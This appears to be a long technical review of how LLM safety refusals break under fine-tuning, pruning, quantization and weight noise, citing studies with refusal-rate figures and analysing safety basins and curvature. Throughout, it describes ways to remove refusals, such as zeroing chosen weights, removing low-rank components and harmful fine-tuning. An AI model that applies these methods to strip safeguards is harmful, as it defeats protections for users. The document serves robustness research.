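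The choice of test matters because a fine-tuned model can keep its refusals on one list of requests and lose most of them on another. After medical fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one benchmark, HarmBench, but only 22.1% of those in another, AdvBench. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for Kimi-Audio, a model that takes speech as input. Fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised its harmful-response rate from 4.62% to 71.15% on AdvBench, but only from 14.16% to 15.34% on a second set of 939 harmful prompts.

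Fine-tuning that weakens safety often leaves general ability intact. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam stayed the same, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that 100 benign examples are sometimes enough to seriously damage safety.

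### Chosen weights

Fine-tuning usually changes many weights at once, so it is hard to tell from fine-tuning which weights refusals depend on. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama 2 chat that matter for refusals but not for general ability. They estimated how much removing each weight would change the loss on harmful requests answered with refusals and on ordinary instructions answered helpfully, and wanted weights with a large effect on the first set and a small effect on the second.

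Such weights made up about 3% of the model. After Wei and colleagues set them to zero, the model answered more than 90% of harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six tests of general ability stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. Wei and colleagues describe this loss as mild, but most of the questions have only two or four possible answers, so guessing would score nearly 40%. A fall from 58% to 50% would remove more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

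A second experiment separates safety from general ability more cleanly. Linear algebra can split a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns into 4,096 simple components, which Wei and colleagues call ranks. Removing fewer than 100 of them from each matrix, about 2.5%, stopped most refusals. In one case the harmful-response rate reached 71% while general accuracy stayed at 58%.

Removing weights can disable refusals without harming general ability only if it spares the weights that both depend on. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusals, including those that other tasks also need, general accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important rank brought it down to 38%. This makes sense because a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful. Refusals use many of the same weights as other tasks,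 plus a small set that other tasks don't need.

If that small part was responsible for the model's safety, then leaving it unchanged during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that mattered most for safety and fine-tuning the others on harmless examples from Alpaca.

| Share of weights frozen | Harmful-response rate after 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
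|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped against fine-tuning on ten examples but hardly at all against 50, even when it covered two thirds of the model. Refusals can therefore break through changes to weights other than the ones whose removal breaks them. Fine-tuning can still change the inputs that a frozen weight receives from earlier layers, and later layers can still override its output. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism.

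Another possible explanation is geometric and doesn't require a new pathway. Freezing a weight stops fine-tuning from moving along that weight's axis, but a direction that matters for refusals may combine many weights. Suppose that refusals depended on a single stiff direction to which every weight contributed equally. With 67% of the weights frozen, fine-tuning could still move the other 33% along their part of that direction. The curvature along this part would be a third of the original, so fine-tuning would have to go √3, or about 1.7, times as far to do the same damage. Freezing should work better if the frozen weights contribute more than their share, but it may still not prevent all the damage.

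The freezing experiment is good evidence that safety does not sit in a small set of weights. Safety could still be sensitive along a few directions, because a single direction can involve many weights. The experiment does not show that such directions are sloppy for ordinary text, although the first experiment shows that some changes damage refusals much more than general ability.

### Rounding

Developers compress models for practical reasons and choose methods that preserve quality, so compression is a good test of whether quality measures would reveal a loss of safety.

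The commonest method is quantization, which rounds the weights to a limited set of values. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16. Simple rounding moves each weight to the nearest permitted value. Better methods also look at what the rounding does to the model's calculations. As Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, explain, the usual aim is to keep the output of each layer close to the original on a small sample of text. If rounding changes one row of a weight matrix by d, the average squared change in that row's output is

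dᵀKd

where K is the average of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x. This has the same form as the curvature formula for the loss. A method that minimizes it tolerates large errors in directions that barely affect the layer's output on the sample text, and avoids errors in the others. If the sample contains no harmful requests, nothing in the formula protects the calculations that lead to a refusal. They may survive anyway, for instance because ordinary text uses the same weights.

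Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether they do. The study covers six open models from the Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral families, with one to seven billion weights each, and compares six reference versions with 45 compressed ones. Of the compressed versions, 34 are in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. The other 11 are 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to limit the damage from rounding.

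Every version answered the same questions. Kadadekar measured quality by how closely the answers matched reference answers in meaning and wording, and by how coherent they were. Separate prompts tested refusals, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A version counted as a hidden danger if its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its quality improved or dropped by 2 points at most.

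Nine versions met this definition and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The worst was Llama 3.2 1B compressed with GPTQ, whose refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 percentage points even though its answers moved 8 points closer in meaning to the reference answers. Phi-2's refusal rate fell by 55 points with GPTQ, while its quality score rose by 3. The larger Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell by 16 points with AWQ and 12 with GPTQ, and its quality score barely changed.

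Quality and safety sometimes fell together. The AWQ and GPTQ 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B became worse at everything, which any quality check would have caught. But in each of the 36 pairings of quality and safety measures that Kadadekar examined, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others.

Refusal rates changed little in many versions. According to a judging model, no GGUF version with 4 to 8 bits changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. The AWQ and GPTQ versions also have 4 bits, so the damage depends on the method and the model as well as the number of bits.

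The results also depend on how refusals are scored. One hidden danger was a 3-bit GGUF version whose refusals had fallen by 13.6 points on the study's direct measure. By the judging model's labels, no 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points, which is below the threshold. The largest losses appear with either method, as the judging model's labels also show changes of more than 50 points among the AWQ and GPTQ versions. Relabelling 11,470 responses with a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed none of the ten classifications.

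A more serious limitation for the question of sloppy directions is that Kadadekar's quality scores don't measure ordinary loss. Rounding is unlikely to make a small model much better, so a gain of 8 points suggests that the score is sensitive to things like style or length. Wee and colleagues report a measure closer to ordinary loss, perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a lower value means better prediction.

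The comparison for Llama 3.1 8B covered 4-bit methods that round both the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. It measured safety with SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, so the results reflect the model's judgements about safety, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | General accuracy | SafetyBench accuracy |
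|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, not rounded | 6.14 | 67.2% | 50.3% |
| Safety-trained, not rounded | 7.23 | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Rounded with OSTQuant | 8.29 | 65.3% | 57.5% |
| Rounded with SpinQuant | 8.57 | 64.6% | 54.9% |
| Rounded with QuaRot | 8.81 | 63.0% | 54.8% |
| Rounded with DuQuant | 9.22 | 62.3% | 51.6% |
| Rounded with Wee and colleagues' method | 8.41 | 65.5% | 60.1% |

Among the four existing methods that Wee and colleagues compared, lower perplexity always went with higher safety, so perplexity was useful for judging which method was safest. Their own method, which steers the rounded model towards the safety-trained model's outputs and away from the pretrained model's, is the exception. It kept more safety than OSTQuant at a slightly higher perplexity. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that perplexity and safety are decoupled.

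Low average loss on ordinary text does not guarantee safety. The size of the drops in safety score shows this better than their order does. Fine-tuning had raised the SafetyBench score by 12.3 points, and OSTQuant removed 5.1 of them, about two fifths, while raising average loss by only 0.14. The pretrained model has the best perplexity in the table, even though it has had no safety training.

### Pruning

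Earlier work by Junyuan Hong and colleagues reported that pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, harms safety more than rounding the weights does. Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tried to explain why in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. It is a direction in activation space, not weight space, and refusals depend heavily on it in many models. Chhabra and Khalili measured how far compression turned this direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After rounding to 8 or 4 bits, the similarity to the original was at least 0.99 in both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After pruning half of the weights, it was between 0.34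 and 0.90. They conclude that rounding is safer than pruning because it barely changes the refusal direction.

Other results make this explanation doubtful. They pruned Llama 2 in three ways and Llama 3 in two, with the following effects on the harmful-response rate:

| Model and pruning method | Similarity of refusal direction | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, smallest weights | 0.34 | 16% | 60% |
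| Llama 2 7B, Wanda with refusals as sample text | 0.35 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 16% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda with refusals as sample text | 0.73 | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 1% | 4% |

How far the refusal direction turns is not a reliable guide to how often a model refuses. Wanda is a pruning method that considers the typical size of a weight's inputs as well as the weight itself. When the sample text consisted of refusals, Wanda turned the refusal direction in Llama 2 almost as far as the cruder method did, yet the model refused about as often as before. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction kept a similarity above 0.97 to the original in every rounded version examined, although some of the AWQ and GPTQ versions had lost more than half of their refusals.

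Wanda's results also show that safety can largely survive losing half of a model's weights, at least on direct requests. It held up less well against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text added to a request to break refusals. With ordinary instructions as the sample text, the suffixes succeeded 24% of the time on pruned Llama 2, up from 9%, and 13% on pruned Llama 3, up from 1%.

The one method that broke refusals on direct requests, removing the smallest weights, also harmed general ability. Llama 2 pruned this way had the lowest or joint-lowest score on all five general tests that Chhabra and Khalili ran on the pruned models, so a quality check might well have flagged it. The AWQ and GPTQ versions are therefore stronger evidence than this pruned model on whether safety can disappear unnoticed.

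Comparisons of rounding with pruning are also rarely fair, because removing half of the weights is a much more drastic change than rounding to 8 bits. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, matched the two by perplexity in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Rounding to 6 bits raised perplexity about as much as removing the smallest 16–18% of the weights. Duan then tracked thousands of features, patterns in the activations that researchers can often interpret. Features damaged by one method were nearly always damaged by the other, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Pruning may therefore have a bad reputation partly because people prune so heavily.

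Duan found that a model can change substantially inside without an increase in its average loss. Rounding Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits lowered its perplexity by 5.6%, but 18.7% of its active features no longer closely tracked their original values. Most of these features were blurred rather than destroyed. The study did not test refusals.

### What "small" means

The changes described so far are small in different ways. Size can mean the number of training examples or gradient steps, the share of weights that change, the rank of the change, or the distance the weights move in weight space. A change that is small by one of these measures is often not small by another.

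The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor guide to how much safety training is lost. Wei and colleagues found a harmful-response rate of 94% in Llama 2 after training on 100 Alpaca examples, whereas Qi and colleagues found 16.1% after one pass over the full Alpaca dataset. Scoring explains some of the gap, because Wei and colleagues counted every response without a refusal phrase as harmful, while Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful responses. But when Qi and colleagues scored the same GPT-3.5 Turbo outputs both ways, the results differed by only about 13 points. The two teams also tested the models with different requests. Training settings probably matter too, since a few examples can change the weights a lot if the steps are large or repeated often enough.

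The number of steps and the rank of a change also don't reliably measure its size. Steps can be of any length, and a change that affects a small share of a matrix's rank can still be large. For example, removing 100 of 4,096 equally large components from a matrix lowers its rank by only 2.4%, but the length of that change is √(100/4096), or about 16%, of the matrix's length.

The share of weights changed can overstate or understate the size of a change. Setting 3% of the weights to zero, if they are of typical size, produces a change with a length of √0.03, or about 17%, of the length of all the weights together. Simple 4-bit rounding changes nearly every weight but moves the model about as far. If the largest weight in a row is four times the typical size, the permitted values are 4/7, or 0.57, of a typical weight apart. Rounding errors spread evenly between two permitted values have a typical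 size of that spacing divided by √12, or 16% of a typical weight. The same calculation for 8-bit rounding gives about 1%.

By comparison, the five gradient steps that took Llama 2 from 0.3% to 50.0% changed each weight by at most roughly 0.00025, because the optimizer that Qi and colleagues used normally limits how much a weight can change per step. Weights in a matrix with 4,096 columns are typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in size, because much larger ones would make the numbers grow from layer to layer. Fine-tuning therefore moved the model by less than 2% of the length of its weight vector. The following distances are rough estimates that assume the weights have bell-shaped distributions.

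| Change | Share of weights changed | Distance, relative to the weights' length | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | Nearly all | About 1% | Very little |
| Five steps on ten harmful examples | Nearly all | Under 2% | Half of harmful requests answered |
| 4-bit rounding | Nearly all | 10–16% | From very little to a loss of 68 points |
| Setting chosen weights to zero | 3% | About 17% | Over 90% of harmful requests answered |
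| Setting the smallest weights to zero | 50% | About 27% | 60% of harmful requests answered |

Five steps of fine-tuning damaged safety training far more than rounding to 4 bits did in many other models, although the rounding moved the weights perhaps ten times as far. This is not a controlled comparison because the models differ, but rough arithmetic can't explain a tenfold difference in distance.

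How far a model's weights can move before it stops refusing harmful requests depends heavily on the direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by the same distances along the directions to three fine-tuned versions: an official one from Qwen's developers, one trained on Alpaca, and one trained for ten steps on harmful examples. The model kept refusing for a comparatively long way along the direction to the official version, and stopped sooner along the Alpaca direction. Along the harmful direction, its refusals collapsed almost at once, while its scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact.

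## Why does safety survive random weight changes but not chosen ones?

Rounding and fine-tuning both move a model's weights in particular directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage to safety comes from how far the weights move and how much from the direction. Random noise favours no direction, so it is a useful baseline. In 2024, Peng and colleagues added noise to the weights of four open chat models and found that the models kept refusing harmful requests even after a surprising amount of it.

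### Drawing a safety landscape

A safety landscape is a graph of a model's harmful-response rate along a line through weight space. To choose the line, Peng and colleagues draw a random number from a bell curve for every weight, which gives a random direction d. The same noise might overwhelm a layer with small weights and barely affect one with large weights, so they rescale the noise in each layer i to the length of that layer's own weights θᵢ:

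d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖

They then move the model along the rescaled direction and score it at each point:

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂)

S is the harmful-response rate and α is the size of the perturbation. At α = 0.1, the noise in each layer has a tenth of the norm of that layer's weights. The graphs cover α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each value of α, the perturbed model answers the first 80 requests in AdvBench, and a keyword check scores the answers. The model always picks its most probable next token, so any change in its answers comes from the weights. Perturbing the weights along two random directions gives a surface instead of a curve.

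The four models were Llama 2 7B chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama 2. In each of them, the harmful-response rate stayed close to its original value for some distance and then rose almost vertically. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a safety basin. Within it, random changes to a safety-trained model's weights leave its refusals intact. They hadn't expected to find one, because a little fine-tuning can remove refusals, and so it seemed possible that any change to the weights would do damage.

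The basins differed in depth and width, and Llama 2 13B had a wider one than Llama 2 7B. The basin shape also appeared when Llama Guard 2, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, scored the responses instead of the keyword check, and when a second set of requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use was used instead of AdvBench.

Noise sometimes had the opposite effect, weakening jailbreaks. Of six prompts that earlier researchers had optimized to break Llama 2, four worked on the original model, but fewer worked on some slightly perturbed versions. Six prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but it makes sense that a prompt tuned to one exact set of weights would work less well on a neighbouring set.

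### Scoring a basin

Peng and colleagues summarize each landscape in a number called VISAGE, the average safety margin over the sampled points:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)], over points where S(α) < S_max

S_max is the worst possible harmful-response rate, 100, and α is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The score is an average over three random directions; using eight gave nearly the same result. The table compares this score with the harmful-response rate on all 520 AdvBench requests.

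| Model | Harmful-response rate | VISAGE with system prompt | VISAGE without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38% | 90.40 | 81.10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 85.32 | 80.68 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.04 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.37 | 73.56 |

Llama 3 has no system prompt of its own, so it was tested with Llama 2's. The score of an older version of Mistral fell from 74.11 to 20.78 without its system prompt. The weights were the same in both tests, so the basin depends on both the weights and the prompt.

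VISAGE is meant to predict how well a model's refusals will withstand fine-tuning. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85.2% of harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2%. After 100 examples, the rates were 95.4% and 96.7%. Llama 2, which has the higher VISAGE score, did remain safer, but only by one to four points, and two models are too few to establish a trend. The paper also lists Vicuna's score as 77.37 in one place and 73.26 in another, so the score itself is uncertain by about four points.

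A more basic problem is that the formula's condition S(α) < S_max, taken literally, drops every point at which the model answers all harmful requests. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it would therefore score 100, and so would one that refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and nothing beyond. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as roughly the average depth of the basin and leave measuring its width to future work.

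Later researchers have nevertheless used VISAGE to test robustness. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares four fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and reports that its own method scored highest, at 56.1. This score is evidence of resistance to random noise, but it is evidence of resistance to further fine-tuning only if random directions have enough in common with fine-tuning directions.

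### What a random step costs

They have very little in common, for reasons that have nothing to do with language models. Let F be the Fisher matrix for harmful requests, which gives the model's safety curvature. By the quadratic formula, a step of length s in the direction u costs about

½ s² (λ₁u₁² + λ₂u₂² + … + λₙuₙ²)

where λᵢ is the curvature along the i-th principal direction and uᵢ is the part of u that lies along it. The squares u₁², u₂² and so on add up to 1. If u is random, no principal direction gets more than any other on average, so each square averages 1/n. The average cost of a random step is therefore

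s² · Tr(F) / 2n

where Tr(F), the trace, is the sum of all n curvatures. A random step thus measures the average curvature, however unevenly the curvature is spread.

For the same reason, about k/n of a random step's squared length lies along a set of k perpendicular directions. If a model has 8 billion weights and its refusals depend on just ten directions, that share is about one part in 800 million. The step's length along those directions is then about one part in 28,000 of its total length, since 28,000 is roughly the square root of 800 million.

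Suppose each of the ten directions has a curvature of 100 and all the others have a curvature of zero. As in the two-weight model, a step of 0.1 along one of the ten raises the loss by 0.5. A random step would have to be about 2,800 long to raise it as much. If a typical weight is about 0.016, the vector of all 8 billion weights is only about 1,400 long. Even noise at α = 0.5, the edge of Peng and colleagues' graphs, would raise the loss by just 0.03. A model can therefore have a very wide basin and still lose its refusals to a chosen step thousands of times shorter than the noise it withstands. If the model in this example did break at the edge of its basin, something other than the ten directions would have to be the cause.

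Trying more random directions hardly helps. The share of a random direction's squared length that falls on the ten directions typically varies by a little under half of its average, and the chance that it reaches ten times its average is less than one in ten million billion. This is probably why three directions were enough for a stable VISAGE score. Random directions in a space this large give much the same result, so their agreement isn't evidence that the basin is equally wide in every direction.

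Researchers studying ordinary loss have run into the same difficulty. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, show that the expected curvature of a random plot depends only on the average curvature of the full landscape. One of their examples is a function that curves upward in 1,000 directions and downward in 900. Most of the curvature cancels, but the small upward excess often makes a random two-dimensional plot look like a simple bowl. They recommend plotting along the directions with the largest positive and negative curvature instead, and using random plots only to estimate the trace of the Hessian. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) likewise advises against judging how well a network will perform on new data by how flat its random plots look.

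The contrast between random and chosen directions also appears in a model's activations. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested four models that refused 92–99% of harmful requests. Removing the refusal direction from the activations at every layer cut the refusal rate to 2–6%, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. Activations have thousands of dimensions, far fewer than the billions in weight space, but a random direction still overlaps very little with the refusal direction.

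### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

In a paper first posted in 2025 and published at a conference in 2026, Chen and colleagues compared random directions of weight change with deliberately harmful ones. Their noise had the same typical size σ for every weight, instead of scaling with each layer. They measured basic language ability, mathematics and coding as well as safety.

Qwen2.5 models of three sizes had basins for all four abilities. The basin for basic ability was small in the model with 0.5 billion weights and larger in the one with 7 billion. The model with 32 billion had the largest basins, nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion model when measured by the noise on each weight. Because the 32-billion model also has more weights, the total distance it could move was about four times as great.

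Chen and colleagues used a statistical bound to estimate, from a sample of random directions, what share of all directions is safe. At the noise level they report, the share is more than 90%. This kind of result takes few trials. If 44 random directions out of 44 leave a model intact, one can be 99% confident that over 90% of all directions would. But the dangerous directions are in the remaining share, and the ten sensitive directions in the example above would have no visible effect on such a test.

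When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging directions instead of choosing random ones, they consistently found a sharp landscape, where small weight changes do a lot of damage. They also found that adversarial fine-tuning moves the weights along nearly worst-case directions. This fits the result for Qwen2.5-7B, which suddenly stopped refusing harmful requests as its weights were moved toward those of its harmfully fine-tuned version, while its other scores held up.

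Chen and colleagues put the size of the basin for Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.003 per weight, or a distance of about 251 in weight space.

| Change from Qwen2.5-7B | Distance |
|---|---|
| Noise at the edge of the basin | 251 |
| Official version for long documents | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, larger steps | 101 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, smaller steps | 38 |
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench | 27 |
| Return to the pretrained model | 26 |

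Fine-tuning on the harmful requests in AdvBench moved the model about a tenth as far as the noise did. The pretrained model, which has had no safety training, is equally close to the safety-trained one, so a model can be within the basin's radius and still be unsafe. Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning that stays inside the basin should preserve earlier abilities, but distance alone can't guarantee this.

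They do prove a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It concerns a model's average score under noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. Imagine a cloud of noisy copies around the original weights and a second cloud around weights a distance r away. If r is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so their average scores must be similar. The difference is at most

r / (σ√(2π))

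A larger basin thus gives a stronger guarantee, which is why the paper argues for enlarging basins. But with σ = 0.003, a complete collapse is possible under the formula once r reaches 0.0075. Chen and colleagues list a larger radius of 0.1 for the guaranteed region, but this is still less than 1/200 of the distance the weights move during fine-tuning on AdvBench.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, studied another direction, the line from an unaligned model to its safety-trained version. Llama 2 stayed safe over a long distance along this line but only a short distance along harmful fine-tuning directions. They call this a narrow safety basin and train models with a penalty for leaving the line.

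However, their statement that movement at right angles to the line quickly destroys safety is too broad. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any given line, and the original basin withstands random movement. The observation must therefore apply to some perpendicular directions but not to most of them.

A supporting measurement also looks doubtful. Yang and colleagues report an average cosine similarity to the line of 0.00063 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones, and conclude that harmful directions are unusually close to perpendicular. But two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions should have a typical similarity of about 0.00001. By that standard, the harmful directions are less perpendicular to the line than chance would predict. The comparison could still be sound if they calculated similarity over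 much smaller pieces of the model, where larger similarities occur by chance.

### Is the flat floor real?

The two main papers disagree about whether the basin shape is unique to safety. Peng and colleagues concluded that it is, because Llama 2's scores on multiple-choice questions about algebra, American history and foreign policy changed gradually as the noise increased. Chen and colleagues found basins for general abilities too.

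Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models are scored. They grade the text a model generates, which changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. The multiple-choice tests instead compare the probabilities of the possible answers, which change smoothly with the weights.

For example, suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with either a refusal token, which has a probability of 0.99, or a token that begins an answer. Noise that lowers the refusal token's probability to 0.6 raises the loss on it from 0.01 to 0.51, but the model still refuses, so its harmful-response rate doesn't change. If a little more noise takes the probability below 0.5, the model complies. The harmful-response rate can therefore stay flat across a safety basin while the model steadily loses confidence in refusing.

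This can't be the whole explanation, because a multiple-choice answer is also either right or wrong. The difference probably depends on how close the model's decisions are. If the model refuses nearly all harmful requests by a wide margin, a little noise changes none of those decisions. If it is unsure about many exam questions, the same noise corrects some answers and spoils others. Llama 2's algebra score peaked at α = 0.2, which looks more like luck than a real improvement.

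Besides mistaking a repeated system prompt for a refusal, keyword scoring counts gibberish as harmful because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. Llama 2 produced only strings of unconnected words at α = −0.5 and α = 0.5, so the harmful scores at the far ends of the graph reflect incoherent output rather than help with crimes.

To check that incoherence didn't explain the edge of the basin, Peng and colleagues measured perplexity on everyday requests. It stayed low until the noise exceeded about 0.4, but the harmful-response rate was already high before that. They also printed sample answers along one direction. At α = −0.25, Llama 2 solved a simple sum and gave advice on creating computer viruses. At α = 0.25, it refused to help with viruses but failed to do the sum. So noise can remove refusals without making a model incoherent, though a few samples don't show how often. The difference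 between the two sides also shows that the quadratic formula, which gives the same value for a step and its exact opposite, is no longer accurate at this distance.

Chen and colleagues argue that scoring alone doesn't explain basins. A threshold explains why a score doesn't change until some point, but not why that point is so far away or why the model then loses all its abilities so quickly. They compare this pattern with experiments in which removing some of a model's modules barely affects its performance, but removing more makes it fail abruptly. Basins also grow with model size, which supports their argument because small and large models are scored the same way.

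They guess, without claiming to know the cause, that large models have many equivalent settings of the weights, close enough together to fill most of the surrounding space. For instance, rotating the matrices that an attention head uses to match tokens leaves the output unchanged if the rotations cancel. A rough count suggests that there are too few such changes to fill most of the space. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, and each allows at most 128 × 128 of them, which gives at most about 17 million degenerate directions, or a quarter of one percent of the total. More than 99% of a random step would lie outside these directions. A low average curvature explains the wide floor more simply, and it does not require the curvature to be exactly zero.

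### What a wide basin promises

A wide basin is good evidence that refusals will survive changes that resemble random noise. Rounding to 4 bits moves a model about as far as noise at α = 0.10–0.16, and the 4-bit GGUF versions in Kadadekar's study kept nearly all their refusals. Some AWQ and GPTQ versions did not, perhaps because these methods fit their rounding errors to sample text, which makes the errors less like random noise. But nobody has measured the basins of those models.

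A wide basin is a much weaker guarantee of safety under fine-tuning than under random weight changes, because training follows a gradient in particular directions. The path of Llama 2 during harmful fine-tuning would hardly have shown on a plot of random directions, so Peng and colleagues plotted the landscape along the line from the original model to the fine-tuned one. On that plot, each pass through the data moved the model further towards the edge of the basin and eventually out of it. Adding 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones kept the model inside.

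The contrast between noise and fine-tuning shows that safety curvature is uneven. If every direction had the same curvature, a harmful step would do no more damage than a random one of the same length. If refusals in Qwen2.5-7B survive noise of length 251 but not fine-tuning on AdvBench, which moves the weights by 27, then the model tolerates random steps at least 9.3 times as long as steps in the fine-tuning direction. If the quadratic formula is roughly right, damage grows with the square of the length, so the curvature in the fine-tuning direction must be at least 87 times the average.

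At most one direction in 87 can have a curvature 87 times the average, or the average would be higher. In a model with 7 billion weights, there could be as many as 80 million such directions. The true number may be far smaller, since refusals disappear early along the harmful direction, but the basin experiments are equally consistent with ten sensitive directions and with millions. They also don't show how stiff those directions are for ordinary text, because a random step averages over all directions.

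## Can a direction be negligible for average loss and decisive for safety?

Curvature depends on the inputs used to measure it, so in principle a direction can be sloppy for ordinary text and stiff for harmful requests. Systems biologists considered a similar possibility when they looked for experiments that would determine parameters earlier data had left uncertain.

### The same model under different measurements

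Gutenkunst and colleagues argued that modellers should care more about predictions than parameter values, because fits to collective behaviour leave so many parameters poorly constrained. In 2010, Apgar and co-workers responded by searching more than 160,000 possible experiments on growth-factor signalling and picking five that together should determine all 48 parameters of Brown's model to within 10%. Each experiment left different combinations of parameters uncertain. Critics answered that the model would still be sloppy and that the plan needed too much data.

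Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto took up the dispute in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*. One of their six examples is a chain of 14 substances, each of which turns into the next, with 16 parameters. They compared two ways of taking 56 measurements, using the same equations for both. When they measured only the first and last substances, 28 times each, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix spanned about 20 orders of magnitude. The span fell to about six orders when they measured all 14 substances four times each. This is probably because a slower reaction early in the chain and a faster one later can offset each other's effects on the final substance, but not on the substances between them.

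The timing of measurements also affected how sloppy a model was. In a model of yeast turning glucose into ethanol, two parameters affect only the last part of the ethanol curve. With 30 evenly spaced samples, the smallest eigenvalue was a billionth of the largest. Doubling the number of samples raised that ratio to 430 billionths, but taking 30 samples at better-chosen times raised it to 1,300 billionths. Noisier data generally made the models sloppier.

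Chis and colleagues also distinguish sloppiness from uncertainty. After they added well-chosen experiments, the chain was still sloppy, but they could estimate its parameters to within 4.7% on average and 10.5% at worst. This is possible because sloppiness is a ratio of eigenvalues. If better data halve every axis of the ellipsoid of plausible parameters, all the estimates improve but the ratio stays the same. A sloppy direction can therefore still have a measurable effect.

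### When new experiments break the model

White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) argue in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that making sloppy parameters matter has a drawback. They tried Apgar's five experiments on a simulated cell slightly more realistic than Brown's model, which treats each enzyme reaction as a single step. The simulated cell has separate steps for the enzyme binding its target and releasing the product, which raises the number of parameters from 48 to 70. The researchers chose the extra parameters so that Brown's single-step simplification would cause an error of at most 10% in any one reaction.

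They then generated 7,000 noisy data points from the simulated cell and fitted Brown's model to them. If the shortcut were harmless, the total squared error, measured in units of the noise, would be about 7,000. It was typically above 100,000 and never below 96,000. The five experiments had made some of Brown's sloppy parameters matter, but also some details that his model leaves out. About 60 combinations of the detailed model's parameters now had effects larger than the noise, and a model with 48 parameters cannot reproduce them all.

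The fit succeeded in reducing the uncertainty of every parameter to less than 40%, when some had been uncertain by a factor of a million. But the model could no longer predict anything useful. Once White and colleagues allowed for the model's errors, the plausible values for a protein's activity spanned almost the full range of possible values.

Their other example uses real data from mice. A six-parameter model of DNA repair predicts how many cells in the gut survive two doses of radiation. When fitted to 19 experiments, the model had a systematic error of about 0.76 times the experimental noise, and it explained why a large dose followed by a small one has a different effect from the reverse. White and colleagues then added nine experiments chosen to constrain the parameters and repeated seven others. The systematic error rose to 2.0 times the noise, and the model no longer predicted the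 effect of dose order.

They conclude that sloppiness helps models predict, since a model can get many details wrong if those details don't affect the observations. Two examples show that choosing experiments in this way can backfire, but not how often it does. The two sides disagree about whether trying to estimate sloppy parameters is worthwhile, but they agree that a parameter combination can be unimportant in one set of experiments and important in another.

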